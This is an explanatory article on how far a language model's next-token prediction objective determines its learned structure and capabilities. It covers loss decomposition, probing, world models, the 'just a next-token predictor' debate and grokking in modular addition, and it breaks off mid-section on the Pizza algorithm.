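# Does the training objective determine what a neural network learns? Prediction, learned structure and capability

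## What a prediction objective specifies and what it leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train such models mainly to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. The training objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, which for a language model is usually the average error of these predictions. People often infer from this what the trained network can or cannot be doing internally. Whether those inferences hold depends on how much the objective determines about the network's learned structure and capabilities. Learned structure means the representations and computations present in the network after training. Capabilities are the kinds of task it can then perform, including on inputs unlike its training data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research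 on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

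The numbers that training adjusts are the network's weights, and large models have billions. Most current language models arrange them in a design called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how strongly each earlier position bears on the current one and brings over a weighted mix of what is there. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at a position after any layer is therefore a plain sum:

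current vector = initial vector of the token + everything that attention heads and MLPs have added so far

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

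### The loss and the update

Suppose the training text contains "the train leaves from platform nine", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "nine" a probability of 0.25. The cross-entropy loss at this position is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, so here it is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

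Gradient descent is the learning algorithm, the procedure that changes the weights to improve the objective. It computes, for every weight, the derivative of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × derivative

Suppose there are only four candidate tokens and their scores are equal, so each has probability 0.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. That gives −0.75 for "nine" and +0.25 for each of the others. One step of size 1.1, applied directly to the scores, raises the score of "nine" by 0.825 and lowers the others by 0.275, and softmax then gives "nine" a probability of 0.5. In a real network the scores depend on all the weights, so the algorithm uses the chain rule to carry the derivatives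 back through the layers, and averages over many positions in many texts. No step in this procedure refers to grammar, arithmetic or geography, so if the weights come to encode any of them, it is because the changes that did so lowered the loss.

"Trained to predict the next token" describes only one stage of a current chatbot's training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how developers follow next-token prediction with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the updates make well-rewarded answers more likely. These later stages also affect the chatbot's behaviour.

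### What the minimum of the loss fixes

Take one context, and let p be the true distribution of the next token after it and q the distribution that the model predicts. The expected loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of p, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because the text is uncertain. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are equal. For example, the next token might be A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 then has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.325 is entropy and 0.368 is divergence, so training can reduce the loss by at most 0.368 nats.

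Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, uses the same numbers to show that the loss constrains a network's internals in one respect. In the example, two contexts are equally common, and one is usually followed by A and the other, equally often, by B. If the network maps both contexts to the same internal vector, the best it can do is give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and its average loss is 0.368 nats above the minimum no matter how good its final step is. A network that reaches the minimum must therefore preserve every difference between contexts that changes the next-token probabilities.

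A network can preserve those differences in many ways. In another of Chedid's examples, a source picks one of two rules at random and uses it throughout. Under one rule each letter is A with probability 0.8, under the other with probability 0.2. After the sequence AAB, the correct probability that the next letter is A is 0.68. One network might keep a running count of As minus Bs, which is all the information needed for the prediction. A second might redo the calculation from the full sequence at every step, and a third might store a table with an entry for every sequence up to the length used in training. All three would output 0.68 and score the same.

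The question of how far an objective determines a network therefore divides into three:

- Does the objective fix the outputs on familiar data, that is, on the kinds of input that training supplied?
- Does it fix the mechanism, the internal computation that produces those outputs?
- Does it fix the behaviour out of distribution, on inputs of a kind that training rarely or never supplied?

On familiar data, the decomposition gives a nearly complete answer. Each context that occurs has exactly one ideal prediction, and any network that reaches the minimum makes that prediction. Real training only comes close to the minimum, so a trained network approximates the ideal predictions.

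The training objective determines a network's internal mechanism much less than its outputs, and this can be proved for a simple enough network. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers and no non-linear step, which multiply the input x by one matrix of weights and then by another to give the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output unchanged because the two changes cancel, but the hidden activity between the layers changes from W₁x to QW₁x. For a task about placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without reducing accuracy.

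The prediction objective constrains a transformer's last step more than its earlier layers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a theorem about models that score each token by comparing a final vector with a stored one. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole available space, then the final vectors of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The theorem does not restrict earlier layers, and it requires exact equality. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their final vectors remain far from any linear relation, and they found substantial differences between trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. Training stops short of the exact minimum,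 so the approximate result is the relevant one for real models. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found that similar models can also differ in how they work internally. Language models of nearly equal accuracy, trained from different random seeds, can rely on different numbers of attention heads for the same answer.

The loss barely constrains what a network does out of distribution, because it weights each context by how often the context occurs, and a context that never occurs has no weight. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a transformer trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules, that the counts match and that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a continuation could still make the counts match.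 The transformer produced such continuations for 43.7% of the eight-letter prompts of this type, averaged over 20 random seeds. Two further models were trained with an extra term, one using helpful examples and the other poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the unfamiliar prompts varied widely.

In ordinary text, though, hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues address this case with a proof about in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealised model that has this ability and construct a second model that lacks it on prompts of a given, sufficiently large length. The divergence between the two models can be made arbitrarily small, because long prompts of that exact form are so rare that failing on them barely changes the average.

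### Inductive bias

Where the loss leaves a network's behaviour open, other parts of the training set-up determine it. The data determine which contexts occur and how often. The architecture makes some computations easier to express than others. Initialisation gives the weights random starting values that depend on a seed, so two otherwise identical runs can reach different solutions. The result also depends on the optimiser, which covers the version of gradient descent, its step sizes and the order of the examples. Regularisation adds a pressure separate from prediction, usually a penalty on large weights.

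Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training set-up to reach some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% result to inductive bias by elimination. The loss cannot explain the result, so something else in the set-up must, but the comparison does not show which part.

Braun and colleagues can give a more specific result because their networks are simpler. Among all the weights that solve the hierarchy task, those with the smallest sum of squares, which a penalty on large weights favours, produce hidden vectors that are unique up to rotation and reflection. For these weights, the data fully determine how similar any two items' hidden vectors are. Requiring the outputs to withstand noise in the weights also narrows the choice of solutions, but requiring them to withstand noise in the inputs does not. Network size may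 have a similar effect, since wider networks ended up with more similar representations in Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data.

### Looking inside a trained network

Many different mechanisms could produce the same loss and outputs, so researchers study a network's internal activity, the numbers in its residual stream and layers as it processes an input. They mostly look for features, which are directions in this activity that represent properties of the input, such as a word being a verb. Individual neurons are often poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. A popular but unproven explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere with each other.

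A linear probe is a model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. The researcher records activity vectors for many inputs, labels each with the property, fits a weighted sum that predicts the label, and tests it on new inputs. High accuracy can mislead, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which labels. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label, and subtract its score from the first probe's score.

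*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used this corrected score to follow 12 lexical, grammatical and semantic properties through the training of two Pythia models, which are open language models with public snapshots from throughout training. It also measured how sensitive the next-token loss was to changes along the directions each probe found. For several properties, this sensitivity peaked early and then fell, while the probe's score rose to a plateau. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss depends on a property at that point in training.

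A more basic limitation of probing is that a network can carry information without using it. Activity vectors have so many dimensions that a probe may well find a weighted sum that picks out a property that plays no part in the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported that networks encode linguistic properties of sentences even when their task does not require them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but replacing the activity there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity of those tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

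Establishing use takes an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activity, made to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. One method deletes what a probe has found. If h is the activity vector and w the probe's direction, the researcher substitutes

h − (h·w / w·w) w

which has no component left along w. If the network then does worse at some task, the deleted information probably contributed to it, though the deletion may have damaged other features as well. If nothing changes, the question stays open, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies part of the activity from a run on one input into a run on a second. When the output shifts towards what the first input would have produced, the copied part carries information that the network uses.

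With enough interventions, researchers can sometimes trace a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit has two attention heads. The first marks each position with the token that came before it. The second uses those marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Barez and colleagues caution that such accounts are often incomplete, because other components may contribute to the same behaviour.

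### World models

Much of the argument about prediction concerns one kind of learned structure, the world model. A world model is an internal representation of the states and rules of whatever produced the data, and the network uses it to make predictions. In a network trained on written records of chess games, a world model would represent the board and how the pieces move.

Many researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. Zhu's definition covers any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a testable definition that covers only states. They say a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its internal activity to a simplified description of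 the world behind the input. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the description from the raw input. Statistics on which words occur together already contain rough linear information about geography, so finding geography inside a language model with a probe does not by itself show that the network computed it. The model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read the description off the output, as one could if the task were to report it. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it.

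Li and colleagues' example of a causal model is in a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron's activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held it at one during text generation, the continuations were favourable, and when they held it at zero, unfavourable. The neuron does not by itself determine the next character, so the model is causal but incomplete. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT. On their definition, a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences without having a model of the game, so accurate prediction does not show that a system has a model.

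## The dispute over "just a next-token predictor" and the comparison with evolution

Critics of language models often call them "just next-token predictors". They use the phrase to make two arguments. The first, about the training data, is that text contains only words, so a system that learns from text alone never encounters the things the words refer to. The second, about the training objective, is that training improves only the system's predictions, so prediction must be all that goes on inside it. The best-known reply, a comparison with human evolution, addresses only the second argument.

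### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a careful version of the argument from data. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language. They represent this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", for instance, the intent concerns an actual window. The training data contain many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn the relation, however much text it processes.

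Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph. An octopus, O, listens in on the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O can manage small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send, and A takes it as meaningful. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that O cannot help, because the task requires connecting words with objects.

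In a more restricted example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without supplying any program's inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They argue that it must fail because the form of a program contains no information about how to execute it. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output that a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That reply is open to question, because a unit test is itself text, and next-token training makes the network predict the stated output whether or not its developer has equipped it to recognise unit tests.

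Bender and Koller also consider whether O could keep up the pretence with enough practice. They answer that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without access to meaning can only memorise, but networks can also learn procedures that work on new inputs. The transformer in the previous section did so when it balanced a's and b's on a type of prompt it had not seen in training.

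Their conclusion is narrower than the slogan "just a next-token predictor." They accept that networks learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and they exempt systems that also learn from pictures or from tasks that specify how pieces of text are related. Their argument also doesn't rule out a world model as Li and colleagues defined it. If O tracked which islander had the rope and used this to predict messages, it would have a partial world model without knowing what rope was.

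### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) goes further and makes a claim about mechanism. It describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random), a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities and no reference to meaning. The paper argues that the model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine is unable to do so. This is a reason to deny communicative intent, but it has little bearing on whether the network represents the states of the world that its text describes, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

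Experiments at the time did support the view that some models understood less than their performance suggested. Bender and Koller describe work on BERT, a 2018 Google model that had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the questions so that individual words no longer predicted the answers, BERT's accuracy fell to chance, evidently because it had relied on those words. This result covers only one model on one test, and a different network with a similar objective could work differently.

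Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that calling a model a parrot is logically separate from claiming that it only predicts. A mechanism that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning, and real parrots imitate sounds without predicting anything.

### The argument from the objective

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects the view that language models are nothing more than predictors and so cannot have beliefs, a common reading of an earlier article by Shanahan. That article said that a bare-bones language model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences, and that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Shanahan would now write "cast as" instead of "reduced to".

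Shanahan explains that the article was about the use of words. The word "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out and then act differently. A simple chatbot can't go and look whether a pot is full, as a person can. The word becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web searches and perhaps a robot body. This position is compatible with any amount of structure inside the network.

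A recent version of the argument does concern internal structure, although it makes a weaker claim than "just" suggests. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, contrast next-token training with learning a rule of the form

next state = f(current state, action)

Next-token training raises the probability of the observed text. Its objective has no separate term that penalises a network for representing states wrongly or updating them wrongly after an action, so a high likelihood does not guarantee a causally consistent model of the world. Alaswad and colleagues accept that probes have found representations of objects, spatial relations and simple physical regularities in language models, but argue that these representations remain fragile because no part of the objective forces them to be consistent.

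To test this, they invented a game called FLUX and wrote its rules in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning, while leading language models played from text. The agents won about 79% of their games and the language models about 11%. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state of play. But besides having a different objective, the agents had direct access to the game's state and had practised the game itself, so the result does not show how much the objective contributed.

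Alaswad and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ, or about 37% for p = 0.99 and n = 100. The formula applies only if errors are independent and the model never corrects them. It also describes how a model generates text, not what training led it to represent.

### Claims of incapacity

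Bender and Koller drew a conclusion about capability as well as meaning. They prompted GPT-2 five times with "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once continued with a story instead. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", not just GPT-2.

AI systems have since gone far beyond arithmetic. "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. These results refute flat claims that systems built on language models cannot do mathematics, but they do not show how much prediction contributed, because those systems had further training.

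GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, helps isolate the effect of the prediction objective because its training consisted of predicting text. Given a few strings that followed a pattern, it could complete a new string in the same way. In *Large Language Models*, a short overview of his work, Shanahan writes that he would not have expected such a simple objective to produce this ability.

Whether any result could refute the deflationary position depends on how its defenders state it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro asks sceptics to name a testable criterion that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal, and that they will not change once a system has met it. Bender and Koller partly do this by predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test. Their position on translation is harder to refute. Some systems learn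 to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller write that if these became as accurate as systems that learn from translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. The dispute would then be about the meaning of "understanding" rather than what the network can do or contains. Gilestro mainly argues that complete systems with tools and memory are intelligent, and makes very few claims about models that have had only their initial training.

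### The reply from levels

Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, replies to the argument from the objective. Alexander begins with evolution, which selected genes for survival and reproduction. Genes cannot encode a particular mother's face or the vocabulary of a native language, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. Alexander treats this as the brain's most powerful learning algorithm. A brain that learns this way acquires knowledge of the world because knowledge improves its predictions. For example, someone who knows that tigers pounce can better predict the next few seconds after meeting one.

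Language models have a similar history on Alexander's account, and he matches the two level by level:

| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which selects for reproduction | AI companies, which design for profit |
| Learning | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | Knowledge of tigers, methods for doing sums | Probably a world model |

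Evolution selected a person's ancestors for reproduction, and the person may have learned addition partly because it helped them predict what a teacher would say after "three plus three is". But when doing a sum, they think only about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or prediction. Alexander concludes that the slogan confuses levels of optimisation, because the objective that shaped a system does not describe the steps by which it works, in people or in language models. His example from a real network is the geometric mechanism that Claude, Anthropic's model, uses to predict line breaks.

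The evolutionary part of this argument is much older. The central idea of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), taken from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, is that organisms carry out the adaptations evolution gave them and do not themselves aim at reproduction. Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause, shape and consequences of a taste bud, of which only the shape is present in the taste bud itself. The cause is a long history in which ancestors who liked sugar and fat left more descendants. The shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make the organism want more of the same food. The consequences today include overeating, which can reduce a person's chances of having children.

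The training objective helps determine the mechanism a neural network develops, and that mechanism affects, among other things, how the network behaves on inputs outside its training distribution. Similarly, evolutionary selection for one result produced the taste bud, a mechanism that works against that result in a new environment.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) also use evolution to make this point in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They criticize "Justaism", a mocking name for dismissals such as "it's just a next-token predictor" or "it's just a machine" that never say which capacity is missing. They write that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers". The mistake is to assume that a simple objective necessarily produces a simple system. They exempt Bender and Koller from this criticism for offering a substantive argument based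 on the difference between form and meaning.

### How far the comparison goes

Alexander concedes that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because it compares the outer process in humans, evolution, with the inner process in language models, next-token prediction. Next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a lifetime, so the proper comparison is with predictive coding. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning and activity that theory explains, so this comparison rests on less established science than the one with reproduction.

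The objection to the slogan holds despite this difficulty, because it needs only one counterexample to the claim that simple objectives always produce simple systems. Evolution is such a counterexample regardless of how the brain learns. A stronger conclusion, that language models resemble brains because both learn by predicting, would require predictive coding to be true, as well as evidence about the networks.

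Language models are also more closely tied to their training objective than people are to reproduction. Evolution changes genes, and people then learn arithmetic over years. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that do the computing, and each change follows from the loss. A language model also outputs next-token probabilities every time it runs, whereas a person doing arithmetic is not reproducing. Defenders of the slogan can fairly say that "next-token predictor" describes what the network does now as well as how it was trained. But the phrase doesn't explain how the network computes the probabilities, since very different mechanisms can produce the same ones.

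The comparison with evolution also gives no reason to expect a particular mechanism. Bacteria, oak trees and people all descend from ancestors that reproduced successfully, but only people do written arithmetic, so an objective can be compatible with arithmetic without making it likely. The reply from levels shows that the objective alone does not rule out a mechanism, but showing that a given mechanism exists requires other evidence.

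The comparison with evolution does not answer the argument about training data. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the environment in which humans evolved was potentially richer than online text. Bender and Koller cite research in which Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Even if the brain learns by prediction, its inputs include what other people are looking at and how they respond. O, the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, had no comparable inputs.

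In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) respond to the octopus thought experiment. They argue that texts contain knowledge of the world because people have recorded centuries of observation and experiment in them, and that a reader can acquire this knowledge without direct contact with the things described. This is true of human readers, who know about ancient battles only from books. But human readers, unlike the octopus, start with many words that they have already connected to things they have seen. Gomes and Shyam say that their argument implies nothing positive about the abilities of current models.

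Grzankowski and colleagues draw on a different debate in biology. On the gene's-eye view, natural selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull replied by distinguishing replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread. Genes are replicators and organisms are interactors, and an account of evolution needs both. Grzankowski and colleagues argue similarly that although a language model assembles text token by token, an account that mentions only tokens cannot explain how it learned to write coherent sentences and paragraphs.

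They support the analogy with a formal resemblance between natural selection and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a successful response more likely, much as natural selection makes a successful type more common in a population. This resemblance fits the later training of chatbots better than next-token training, in which the data supply the correct token and the model does not try out a response and receive a reward for it.

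Grzankowski and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on biology. It involves two hypothetical models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction cannot explain why only one can give instructions for whisking an egg. The models have the same objective but different training data, and their capabilities differ accordingly.

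They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to develop it as one. In the same way, fine-tuning turns a predictor into a system that answers questions. That may be right about chatbots, but it does not apply to a network trained only to predict.

### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

A separate argument does give a positive reason to expect structure inside a language model. Alexander's examples of the tiger and the teacher both rely on it: the best way to predict what comes next is often to know about whatever produces it. Hussain and colleagues apply this to the people who write the text. Writers have aims, and a network that models those aims can predict their words better. The argument has three premises:

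1. What comes next in a text depends partly on things outside the text, such as the state of a game or what the writer wants.
2. A network that represents those things can therefore reach a lower loss than one that does not.
3. Gradient descent, with the data and the network actually in use, finds such a representation and does not settle for a cheaper approximation.

If all three hold, the trained network contains at least a partial world model. It is hard to deny that text depends on the world. A network can lower its loss by representing outside facts wherever the text so far contains clues to them and they change the next-token probabilities. As Chedid's example showed, a network that merges two contexts with different continuations cannot reach the minimum loss.

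Running code can help a network predict the results in unit tests, but that gain is not enough to ensure that the network learns to run code. Suppose a program defines a function that returns the remainder when a number is divided by ten, and a later test states that for 4,827 the answer is 7. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, on the answer token. It could bring that loss close to zero by running the function or by copying the last digit of the input. If one token in 10,000 is like this, either method lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 nats, so the loss alone does not favour running the function. Copying would fail on other programs, but a large enough collection of such shortcuts might still predict almost as well as a general method.

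The premise about gradient descent is therefore the one that needs evidence. The network that learned to track whether Amazon reviewers were pleased is a small example in its favour, but BERT's reliance on individual words counts against it.

Text also limits what even a perfect learner could learn from it. Alaswad and colleagues treat text as an incomplete record of the states behind it, in which different states can produce similar descriptions. If two states lead to the same probabilities for every possible text, no amount of text can distinguish them, and representing the difference would not improve a network's predictions.

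Researchers rarely know the full state of the world behind a sentence of ordinary text, so they have little to compare a network's internal activity with. They can test the premise more directly by training networks on data from a process whose states and rules they know, such as a board game or an arithmetic operation.

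## Modular addition and the algorithms that one objective can produce

In modular addition, a + b mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so (10 + 3) mod 12 is 1. The task suits experiments on learned structure because the complete table of sums is small and mathematicians know several ways to compute them. Large language models also learn to add, but they learn so many other things that their method of adding is much harder to isolate.

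The usual set-up is a small-scale version of next-token prediction, in which a transformer reads a sequence such as "10 3 =" and learns to predict the next token. The numbers are arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 3 follows 2, so the network has to infer how they are related from the sums in which they occur. Researchers train the network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. The training loss covers only the first part, so a network that memorizes those sums can reach as low a loss as one that learns a general method.

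### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can move from a memorised list of answers to the general method long after it has fitted its training data. In the paper's best-known run, a two-layer transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the division table. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and was almost perfect only near step 1,000,000. The paper calls this late generalisation grokking.

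The delay depends on how much of the table is in the training set. For one operation, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out parts of the table rose almost together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y mod 97, networks trained on as much as 95% of the table only memorised their training data within the time allowed.

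Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside the network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The finished network represented numbers as waves of five particular frequencies. Knowing this, they could return to earlier snapshots and measure how much the network relied on those frequencies, by removing them from its outputs or by removing everything else. Training had three phases, which they measured in epochs, or passes through the training set:

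- **Memorisation, to about epoch 1,400.** The training loss fell, and the network made no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, to about epoch 9,400.** The training and test losses hardly moved, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage on the training sums. The network was gradually replacing its list with the general method.
- **Cleanup, to about epoch 14,000.** The network shed what remained of the list, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

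The network had therefore learned the general method well before it showed in the test results. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality* that noise from the memorised solution had hidden it. The training loss was low at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, so no one could have used it to determine which of the two mechanisms the network was using, or whether the network would answer a new sum correctly.

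### What weight decay contributes

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, each step removes a thousandth of every weight, so a weight that the loss gradient does not restore halves in about 700 steps. Storing each sum separately takes more total weight than the wave method. Once both fit the training data, their losses are nearly the same, so weight decay pushes the network towards the wave method. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell sharply during cleanup, as this explanation predicts. Weaker decay delayed grokking, and without regularisation the networks never grokked.

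Weight decay is not always necessary, however. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run to emphasise how late generalisation can come. In their other experiments, it was the most effective aid they tried and more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. Random noise in the updates also helped, which may be why their network could generalise without weight decay. They normally computed each update from a random batch of examples, which makes updates noisy, whereas Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set every time.

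Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, give a more general account of grokking based on the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss is L-shaped, high for very small weights and low for all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only much later, once its weights have shrunk into that range. Using this account, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

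### The Clock

The method that Nanda and colleagues found in their network later became known as the Clock. It gives each number a an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

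   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. The last layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)).

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. On an ordinary clock, with p = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 lies at 300° and 3 lies at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, the position of 1. The score for 1 is 1.00, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.87.

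With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, which is hard to tell from its own score of 1. The network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment dealt with this by using five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Numbers that are adjacent on one circle are usually far apart on another. For example, a candidate that misses the right answer by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14. But if all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

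Nanda and colleagues confirmed through interventions that the network used these circles. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70% when they removed everything else, presumably because what they deleted was mostly noise. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and carries a running state forward. Changes to that network's weights also showed that its accuracy depended on the frequencies.

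### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks trained on this task always find the Clock. They trained a standard one-layer transformer and a version whose attention weights were replaced with constants, using the same objective, the same modulus (59) and 80% of the table for both. The change matters because the Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies the vectors it moves by weights that depend on the input. Constant attention can only add the vectors together.

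Both networks learned the task perfectly, and both arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle instead of along its edge. It begins with the midpoint of the two numbers' positions:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

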